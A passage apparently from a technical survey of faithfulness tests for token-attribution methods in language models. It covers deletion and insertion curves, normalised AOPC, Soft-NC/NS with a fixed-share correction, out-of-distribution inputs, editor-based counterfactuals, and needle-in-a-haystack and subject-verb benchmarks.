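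1. Compare the logits before and after patching. LRP patches should change only the backward pass, so the logits should match apart from rounding. If they differ slightly, repeat the comparison with 64-bit numbers, since a rounding error will shrink enormously and a real error will stay about the same size. Both runs should use the same type of attention and process the text in the same way. Captum's documentation warns that scoring a response in a single pass can give slightly different logits from generating it token by token. Matching logits don't show that the patch works, because a patch that changed nothing would also pass.

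2. Run the method on a linear model. For $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ with inputs of 2 and 1 and a baseline of zero, IG, gradient × input and LRP should all return 6 and −2. This finds wrong signs, missing factors and errors in the baseline, but it doesn't test attention, normalisation or gates.

3. Check that the relevance adds up, layer by layer if possible, since the layer where the total changes usually contains the mistake. Some losses are expected. Biases absorb relevance, and under AttnLRP so does softmax. CP-LRP on a model without biases is a stricter test because its total should stay almost constant. The position information that a model adds to its embeddings can also hold a share. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored positional encodings and violated conservation as a result. Passing this check doesn't show that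 the shares are right.

4. Compare the individual token scores with those from an existing implementation, on a model that both support. Similar benchmark averages are weaker evidence, since two programs can reach the same average with different heatmaps. If the scores disagree, check how each program groups its multiplications before looking for a bug, since that alone can change the scores.

5. Remove a few tokens and measure what happens. The sample should include high-scoring tokens, low-scoring tokens and the first token, where LXT's developers saw the skew in Qwen 3. Exact agreement with leave-one-out isn't the aim, since the method may be designed to credit repeated information. A high-scoring token whose removal has no effect deserves a second test in which any repetitions of it disappear as well. If the output still doesn't change, the programmer should suspect the port or the method's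 suitability for that model.

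## Removing, keeping and replacing the top-scored tokens

A programmer who removes a few high-scoring tokens to check a new implementation is running a small version of the most common test of faithfulness. Many of the results reported above, including those for AttnLRP, GIM and MExGen, come from some form of it. The full test has four steps:

1. Score every token with the attribution method.
2. Rank the tokens by score.
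3. Remove the top $k$ tokens, or keep them and remove everything else.
4. Run the model again and measure how far the target score has moved.

The test uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not affect the result. This is how IG could do well at deletion on OLMoE even though its scores did not sum to the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline.

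### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that mark the passages behind their answers. With $r$ for the set of top-scored tokens and $f$ for the probability of the original prediction, they are:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the top-scored tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and this falls to 0.30 without the top two words and to 0.80 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10.

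The two measures can disagree about the same ranking. If the model needs only one of two mentions of Oslo and $r$ contains one of them, sufficiency is a perfect 0, but comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result for a token that matters. If the model needs two facts together and $r$ contains only one, both scores are high, which is good for comprehensiveness but bad for sufficiency. Reporting both measures therefore gives some information about redundancy that neither provides alone.

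Both also depend on $k$, so papers usually average over several values. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses 10% to 100% in steps of 10 and counts only tokens with positive scores. Comprehensiveness scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared.

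### Deletion curves, insertion curves and the area over the curve

A deletion curve plots the model's output as tokens are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-scored. An insertion curve plots the output as tokens are added to an empty input in the same order. After $k$ steps, the deletion curve shows the output without the top $k$ tokens, as in comprehensiveness, and the insertion curve shows the output with only those tokens, as in sufficiency.

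The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, reduces a curve to one number by averaging the fall in output over all $N$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \text{ without the first } i \text{ tokens in the order})\big]$$

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with a model of four inputs, $f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$. Each input is 1 when present and 0 when removed, so the full output is 1. Because the model is linear, the correct attributions are simply the four weights. Removing the inputs in the correct order, and then in the reverse order, gives these falls:

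| Inputs removed | Highest-scored first | Lowest-scored first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first average is the curve-based comprehensiveness, and the second is the curve-based sufficiency. The difference of 0.25 is the gap between removal orders reported in the tests of AttnLRP and MambaLRP.

Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. Some report the area under a deletion curve of probabilities, where lower is better. Others count how often the predicted class flips, so better attributions score higher on deletion and lower on insertion.

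### The advantage of methods that remove tokens

According to Lyu and colleagues, the most fundamental assumption of these tests is that explanations based on removing tokens are the truth. When $k$ is 1, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out score of the top token, so no method can beat leave-one-out if the test and leave-one-out remove tokens in the same way. For a linear model like $f_1$, leave-one-out gives the best possible order for every $k$.

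The advantage weakens when inputs interact. Another of Edin and colleagues' models is $f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \wedge x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \wedge x_4)$, where each pair contributes only if both inputs are present. The leave-one-out scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Removing the inputs in that order gives an AOPC of 0.85, but removing $x_1$ and then $x_3$ eliminates both pairs' contributions in two steps and gives 0.925. An analyst could search for the order with the highest AOPC and present it as an attribution, which would get the highest possible score by construction.

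Value zeroing directly measures the effect of zeroing a token, but it handles tokens one at a time and can miss the best order for removing several. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) go too far when they argue that this direct measurement should in theory make it the upper limit for deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. Value zeroing still came first in their deletion and insertion tests on Llama. When they removed words from film reviews, its score for flipped predictions was 0.32, against 0.25 for random scores and 0.24 for IG. On Mistral, the attention weights of the last layer came first with 0.34, and value zeroing scored 0.32.

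A method therefore has an advantage whenever the test removes tokens the same way the method does. An evaluator can reduce this advantage by removing tokens in a way that none of the compared methods uses.

### Why curve areas cannot be compared across models

Edin and colleagues show that the AOPC also depends on the model, even when the attributions are perfect. Their second linear model, $f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$, relies mostly on one input. With the correct attributions, its comprehensiveness is 0.90 and its sufficiency 0.35, both better than the 0.75 and 0.50 of $f_1$. The explanations are equally faithful, but $f_2$ gets better scores because it uses fewer inputs.

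Interactions also change the possible range. With $f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \vee x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \vee x_4)$, where one member of each pair is enough, the limits are:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, weight spread over the inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, weight mostly on one input | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$, either input of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$, both inputs of a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

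The worst order for $f_4$ gets a higher score than the best order for $f_3$.

The highest possible AOPC also differs between real models. Edin and colleagues tried every possible removal order for short Yelp reviews and found that the maximum was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC scores across models.

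Their correction, normalised AOPC, rescales each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Suppose an attribution method ranks the inputs of $f_1$ correctly except for swapping the second and third, and for $f_2$ ranks the input with weight 0.1 ahead of the other three. Both rankings have an AOPC of 0.725. After normalisation, the score is 0.90 for $f_1$ and 0.68 for $f_2$, which reflects the more serious mistake on $f_2$.

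Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, which is 479 million for 12 words. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which extends only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders was enough on four of their five datasets, but news articles required 1,000. With five partial orders, the search on BERT took about one minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 1,000-token prompt could need around five million runs of a much larger model.

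Normalisation often changed which model's explanations scored as more faithful, but rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On the news dataset, the rank correlation between the original and normalised comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Someone choosing a method for a single model can therefore usually skip normalisation, but differences in GIM's comprehensiveness scores between models don't show that it explains Qwen better than Llama.

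Also, a normalised score of 1 means only that no order did better on this removal test. The search for limits uses the same altered texts as the test, so normalisation doesn't correct for any strange effects those texts have on the model.

### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the top tokens alike. If the top two tokens score 0.9 and 0.1, comprehensiveness removes both completely. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes masking tokens in proportion to their scores instead. Zhao and Shan used this approach to test ReAGent on autoregressive models.

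The scores $s_i$ must first lie between 0 and 1. In Huang and Chan's version, the test then keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = e_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

Zhao and Aletras zero random parts of an embedding, whereas this formula zeroes the whole vector or leaves it alone. The test measures the change in the predicted next-token distribution by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

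$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2}$$

Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be this distance when tokens survive with probability $s_i$, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they survive with probability $1 - s_i$, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The two measures, normalised soft sufficiency and normalised soft comprehensiveness, are:

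$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher values of both Soft-NS and Soft-NC are better. If zeroing everything moves the distribution by 0.8 and the softly kept text moves it by 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because partly blanking the text sometimes changes the prediction more than blanking it completely.

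Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in these measures. The scores determine how many tokens are kept as well as which ones, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test. A method that gave every token a score of 0.99 would keep 99% of the tokens in the first test and remove 99% in the second. Both results would look nearly perfect, although the scores don't distinguish one token from another.

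Real methods also differ widely in how much they keep. On film reviews with a Llama model, Huang and Chan calculated these averages:

| Scores | Words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

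Random scores beat every established method here, with about four times as many words as the gradient methods.

Several results described earlier, including those for ReAGent and HETA, rely on the uncorrected measures. For Noiser, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which doesn't correct the problem because a higher average score tends to raise both. These methods may still be better than their competitors, but the published comparisons don't show how much of their advantage comes from better rankings rather than higher average scores.

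### Keeping the same share of words

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. It raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen for each text so that their average equals $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, four tokens with scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 have an average score of 0.22. Raising each score to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the test keeps 40% of the tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

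Raising the scores to the power $\alpha$ keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores, so the result still depends partly on how a method spreads its scores. A score of zero stays zero for any positive $\alpha$, so if a method gives zero to 60% of the tokens, no positive $\alpha$ can make it keep more than 40%.

Huang and Chan also introduce an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. In each layer it scores token $i$ by

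$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $o_c$ is entry $c$ of the attention output at the last position, $v_{ic}$ is the same entry of token $i$'s value vector, and $f$ is the logit of the next token. The weight $\lambda_i$ replaces the softmax attention weight. It is the match between query and key, rescaled so that the lowest in the text is 0 and the highest is 1, which spreads the scores over more tokens. The method then adds up the layers. It takes 0.32 seconds per film review on the Llama model, compared with 6.45 for IG and 45.2 for value zeroing. Like raw attention weights, it scores positions whose vectors may already mix several tokens.

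### Recomputed and frozen attention

When the test blanks some tokens, the model normally computes new attention weights for the altered text, which Huang and Chan call dynamic routing. If one mention of Oslo disappears, attention can shift to the other. In their alternative, fixed routing, the model reuses the attention weights from the original text, so attention can't compensate for the missing token.

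Recomputing attention shows what the model would do with the altered text. Freezing attention isolates the information that tokens passed through the original attention weights, so, like CP-LRP's fixed weights, it misses any token whose main effect was to direct attention to other tokens.

An earlier version of Huang and Chan's paper reports results with recomputed attention for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), averaged over five datasets. Higher is better throughout:

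| Scores | Llama π-Soft-NS | Llama π-Soft-NC | Mistral π-Soft-NS | Mistral π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Gradient norm | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Gradient × input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| IG | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
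| Value zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

On Llama, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on both measures. On Mistral, random scores had the best π-Soft-NC. The correction equalized the number of words but therefore did not make the established methods look better than chance. Value zeroing had the best deletion score on Llama but the lowest π-Soft-NS on both models.

Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's grouped-query and sliding-window attention spread importance over more tokens, so random removal does more damage. Llama 3.1 also uses grouped-query attention, so that feature alone can't explain the difference. A few datasets also strongly affect the averages. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, random scores had a π-Soft-NC of 2.38 on Llama, meaning partly blanked prompts disturbed the model far more than fully blank ones did.

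In Huang and Chan's comparison, most methods beat random scores only when the test keeps more than half of the words. When it keeps fewer, most of the input consists of zero vectors, and the model may be reacting more to those than to which words were kept.

The current version of the paper averages over 15 random maskings per text instead of 3 and adds the results with frozen attention:

| Scores | Llama π-Soft-NS | Llama π-Soft-NC | Mistral π-Soft-NS | Mistral π-Soft-NC |
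|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.602 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| Gradient norm | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.644 |
| Gradient × input | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.611 |
| IG | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.601 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.609 |
| Value zeroing | 0.574 | 0.532 | 0.533 | 0.609 |
| ReAGent | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.622 |

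Every method now beats random scores on π-Soft-NS for both models, though ReAGent does so only narrowly. It ran with far fewer steps than its designers used, to save time. The established methods' results are too close to rank with confidence. On Mistral, random scores still match IG on π-Soft-NC, but only because of one dataset of short film-review sentences, where random scores got 1.03 and IG got 0.78. IG did better than random scores on each of the other four datasets.

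With recomputed attention on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores had the lowest π-Soft-NS at 0.51, while the other methods got between 0.59 and 0.62. On π-Soft-NC, random scores got 0.377, slightly above IG and gradient × input, and Grad-ELLM had the highest value at 0.420.

Huang and Chan tuned Grad-ELLM on the same measures they used to compare it with other methods. For each dataset and model, they tried adding up different numbers of layers, from 1 to 32, and chose the number that did best on π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. The other methods mostly ran with default settings. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage, and its leads are often small enough for that to matter.

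### Inputs unlike the training data

Every test described so far gives the model damaged text. The output probability may fall because the model relied on the missing words, or only because it handles broken sentences badly. This is the out-of-distribution problem, and it affects measures of faithfulness as much as it affects the leave-one-out scores discussed at the start.

One proposed solution is to retrain the model. Lyu and colleagues describe ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), an image benchmark that removes the top-scored features from the training and test data and trains a new model on what is left. Retrained image classifiers remained fairly accurate with 90% of their input removed, so much of the damage in ordinary removal tests may come from the unfamiliar images. But retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to use features that the original ignored.

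*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much a model's behaviour on damaged text can influence the scores. It adds a component that detects the cut-up inputs used in the test and changes the model's output only for those, so the explanations of ordinary text do not improve. On a dataset of medical evidence, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. For random explanations, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65.

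Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how abnormal the altered texts are for an autoregressive model. They computed how improbable Gemma-2b, a small model that is now old, found 200 original film-review sentences. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. They then replaced the top 10 to 50% of tokens in several ways, including rewriting by another language model, the editor. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, these percentages of sentences were abnormal, depending on which method had chosen the tokens:

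| What happens to the chosen tokens | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| The model can't attend to them | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| A mask token replaces them | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| An unknown-word token replaces them | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

The deletion row shows that deleting the tokens chosen by KernelSHAP produced abnormal text four times as often as deleting those chosen by the gradient norm. A deletion test that compares these two methods therefore also compares how much they damage the text, and the method that damages it more may score better as a result.

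For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the same kind of reviews, fewer than 4% of the sentences were abnormal under any replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged input better. However, their measure uses the model's own probabilities, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language. The fine-tuned model may have become worse at recognising abnormal text, so the low percentage doesn't prove that its predictions on such text are reliable.

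Soft-NC and Soft-NS also have this problem, although they were proposed partly to avoid it. They replace embeddings with zero vectors at random positions, and such vectors are usually absent from an autoregressive model's training. Zhao and Aletras report that their soft measures favoured more faithful explanations more consistently than the hard ones did. This supports using the sizes of the attribution scores, but the inputs still differ from those used in training.

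### Replacing tokens with an editor

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the editor to build a test that keeps the text fluent. They first train it by masking between 5 and 50% of the tokens in a labelled review, giving it the masked text and the label, and teaching it to reproduce the original. The editor thus learns to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label. The test then works as follows:

1. The model under study classifies a review, for example as positive.
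2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favoured that label over the second most likely one.
3. The test masks the top 10% of the tokens.
4. The editor fills the gaps, aiming for the other label.
5. If the model's prediction doesn't flip, the test masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

A method does well if a small share of masked tokens is enough to flip the prediction. When no flip occurs, the test records 50%, so the average hides how many attempts failed. The share of reviews that did flip is therefore useful as well. With the smallest of the three editors, Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, the results on 200 film-review sentences were:

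| Scores | Fine-tuned: tokens masked | Fine-tuned: flipped | Instruction-tuned: tokens masked | Instruction-tuned: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| Random | 44.6% | 22.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| IG | 45.7% | 18.5% | 44.7% | 23.5% |

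For the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm was clearly better than random, but IG and KernelSHAP were no better than random. IG used a zero baseline and only five steps, far fewer than it usually needs, so its result may reflect a poor approximation. With 200 sentences, a four-percentage-point difference in flip rate could easily be due to chance.

The methods differed much less in performance on the instruction-tuned model, and none consistently beat random scores on a dataset of news topics. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods are generally less effective on models without task-specific training. The instruction-tuned model may instead rely on more of the words, so that any method would need more changes to flip its prediction. For this reason, Edin and colleagues suspect that tests based on flipped predictions have the same weakness as AOPC. Comparing a method with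 random scores on one model is safer than comparing results between the two models.

The ranking of methods was similar for all three editors, even on the instruction-tuned model, where deletion and the special tokens gave inconsistent rankings. This makes the result less dependent on the choice of editor. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained all three editors in the same way, so the editors may share biases.

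### What the editor adds to the measurement

Whether the prediction flips depends on the editor's skill as well as on the attribution. Suppose a review contains "a film about my uncle" and the model's positive prediction depends entirely on a later sentence. If an attribution method wrongly selects "a film", the editor may flip the prediction by filling the gap with "a terrible film". The method would then score well for selecting a convenient place to insert an opinion, even though the prediction did not depend on the original words.

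The random baseline controls for this only in part, because random positions often fall on words for which the editor has few possible replacements. A stricter control would give the editor low-scoring words of the same kind, such as other adjectives or nouns, and check whether changing them flips the prediction just as often. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor could exploit a shortcut in the model. If one word leads the model to predict a negative review, inserting it almost anywhere would flip the prediction.

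The editor test also differs from deletion because it measures how easily new words at the chosen positions can change the output, which is closer to sensitivity than to contribution. Such a test may favour sensitivity scores, just as a deletion test favours leave-one-out. This may partly explain why the gradient norm did so well, while IG and gradient × input, which estimate contributions relative to a zero baseline, did worse.

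Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, where the editor can target a known alternative label. For an open-ended answer, someone would have to choose a different answer as the target, and that choice would affect the result, as the choice of foil does in a contrastive attribution. Basu and Chakraborty's later test fills the gaps with words from other texts instead of using an editor. Those words aren't chosen to push the prediction toward a particular label, but the resulting sentences are often ungrammatical.

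## Tests in which the decisive tokens are known in advance

Removal tests damage the text, so it can be hard to tell whether the output changed because a word mattered or because the sentence stopped making sense. Another kind of test leaves the text intact. The experimenter writes or selects a prompt in which a particular token should determine the output, runs the attribution method, and checks whether that token gets a high score. This works for any attribution method, but how far the result can be trusted depends on how strong the evidence is that the token was decisive.

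### A password in a long text

Zhang and colleagues adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which measures whether a model can retrieve one fact from a long text. Their prompt has four parts:

- a system prompt that asks for short answers based on the document
- a long irrelevant passage, for example about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine
- a message somewhere inside that passage: "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'"
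- a question at the end that asks for the password

"Hagazin" is an invented name, so the model can't have learned the password in training. Zhang and colleagues first confirm that the model answers "Yin", then compute an attribution for that token. They count the system prompt, the message and the question as correct places for the score to fall:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{total score of the system prompt, message and question}}{\text{total score of all tokens}}$$

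They placed the message at depths from 10% to 90% of the text and averaged the results. Two of the methods are new here. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD) uses the model's final matrix to turn internal vectors into scores for vocabulary tokens. A naive baseline gives every token the same score. On LLaMA-2-7B, the hit ratios in per cent were:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
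|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (equal scores) | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Gradient × input | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) | 41.8 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 18.8 |

As the text got longer, the scores of all the established methods moved closer to the naive baseline, and gradient × input fell below it at 4,000 tokens. ABO, which Zhang and colleagues designed, did best at every length. With 10,000-token prompts on a Mistral model and a distilled DeepSeek model, it still scored about 15%, while no other method exceeded 5.6%. When the password was several tokens long, ABO's hit ratio on LLaMA 2 fell from 38% at 1,000 tokens to 14% at 4,000, and AT2's fell from 15% to 4%.

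Zhang and colleagues show an example heatmap in which the misplaced scores fall largely on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". They conclude that existing methods fail to distinguish tokens that attract attention from tokens that influence the output.

### How length lowers the hit ratio

The naive baseline is 7.5% at 1,000 tokens and 1.9% at 4,000, so about 75 tokens count as correct at every length. Adding irrelevant text therefore lowers the hit ratio even if a method distinguishes correct tokens from irrelevant ones equally well. If each correct token always gets ten times the score of each irrelevant one, the hit ratio is 45% at 1,000 tokens, 16% at 4,000 and 7% at 10,000.

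Dividing the average score of a correct token by the average score of an irrelevant one removes this effect. The reported hit ratios imply approximately these values:

| Method | LLaMA 2, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA 2, 4,000 | Mistral, 1,000 | Mistral, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| TokenSHAP | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
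| AtMan | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 8.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 25.2 |

On Mistral, every method separated the correct tokens from the rest better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. On LLaMA 2, the results are mixed. All the methods separated the correct tokens less well at 4,000 tokens than at 3,000, possibly because a 4,000-token prompt nearly fills that model's context limit of 4,096. The gradient methods are close to the naive baseline on LLaMA 2, but much of the general decline that Zhang and colleagues report comes from how they measure it. They also report that methods misplace over 90% of the score at 10,000 tokens, but giving every token an equal score would misplace 99%, and ABO misplaces about 85%.

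The hit ratio also rewards methods that concentrate their scores. If correct tokens score 3 and irrelevant ones score 1, the hit ratio at 1,000 tokens is 20%. Squaring all the scores raises it to 42% without changing the ranking. ABO's objective includes a penalty intended to concentrate the scores on a few tokens, so some of its lead may come from that penalty rather than from a better ranking.

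Zhang and colleagues' pruning test depends only on how the tokens are ranked, not on how concentrated the scores are. They deleted the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. For Qwen3-14B with 90% of the tokens deleted, accuracy was 65.1% with ABO, 56.0% with AT2, 41.0% with the gradient norm and 3.6% with equal scores. ABO therefore kept its advantage in this test. The gradient norm also did far better than equal scores, despite its low hit ratios with other models and prompts.

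### Whether the irrelevant text has no effect

Zhang and colleagues state that the distractor text has zero causal influence on the answer, but they don't test this by removing the text. Confirming that the model answers "Yin" shows that the distractors didn't prevent the right answer, but they could still have changed its probability. The distractors also determine where in the prompt the message appears, and position can matter. In the experiment with three contradictory passwords, the model consistently favoured the first until Zhang and colleagues altered its attention scores.

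A direct test of whether the distractors affect the model's prediction would delete them, first one sentence at a time and then all at once, and measure the log-probability of "Yin". Replacing them with other irrelevant text of the same length would separate the effect of their content from the effect of their length. If deleting the message lowered the log-probability by 10 and deleting all the distractors changed it by 0.5, treating the distractors as irrelevant would be a reasonable approximation. If deleting the distractors changed it by 5, a method that gave them a substantial share of the score might be right.

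A distractor token can have a small positive gradient norm even if deleting it would change nothing, and hundreds of these small values add up. A low hit ratio shows that the gradient norm is a poor way to find the password, but the sensitivities it measures may still be correct.

Counting the system prompt and the question as correct creates the opposite problem, because a method can then score well without finding the password. In the published example, the message makes up only about 17 of the roughly 75 correct tokens. A method that put its entire score on the first token of the prompt would get a perfect hit ratio, because that token belongs to the system prompt. This is a realistic risk, since the first token tends to receive a lot of attention. The share of the score that falls on the message, or the rank of "Yin" among all tokens, would be a stricter measure.

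### The subject of a verb

In ordinary sentences, grammar can make certain tokens decisive. In English, the subject determines whether a present-tense verb is singular or plural, so an attribution for the verb's form should highlight the subject.

Ding and Koehn (2021) used an earlier form of this idea in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. They divided the nouns before a verb into cues, which match the verb's number, and attractors, which don't. When the model predicts the correct verb form, an attribution passes if its highest-scored cue outranks its highest-scored attractor. When the model predicts the wrong form, the attribution has to rank an attractor highest instead, so the test depends on the model's prediction as well as on grammar. They built a similar test from the gender of pronouns.

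A verb also depends on meaning, so Ding and Koehn replaced the model's last layer with one trained to predict only number or gender. In "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" help a model predict "vote" over "sing", but they shouldn't affect whether the verb is plural. These were the pass rates for a 16-layer transformer, where chance is about 50%:

| Method | Number, newspaper text | Number, template sentences | Gender, documents | Gender, template sentences |
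|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| IG | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

SmoothGrad averages the scores over copies of the input with random noise added. On LSTMs, an older type of network, gradient × input did worse than chance on all four datasets. Pass rates depended heavily on the type of network, so a method that does well on one model needs to be retested on another.

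This test is fairly easy to pass, since a method can give most of its score to punctuation as long as it ranks a cue above the attractors. The expected cue may also not be what caused the prediction. The gender templates include openings such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where either pronoun could follow. The transformer predicted a masculine pronoun 78% of the time. If some of those predictions came from a general preference for masculine pronouns and not from "son", the test would penalise an attribution that correctly gave "son" little credit.

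Arras and colleagues built a larger benchmark of about 29,000 natural examples and left the models unchanged. To isolate the verb's number, they explain the difference between the logits of its singular and plural forms, following Yin and Neubig's contrastive approach. A grammar parser identifies the subject, and the benchmark counts only verbs that the model predicted correctly. One of their measures is how often the subject is among the two highest-scored tokens:

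| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
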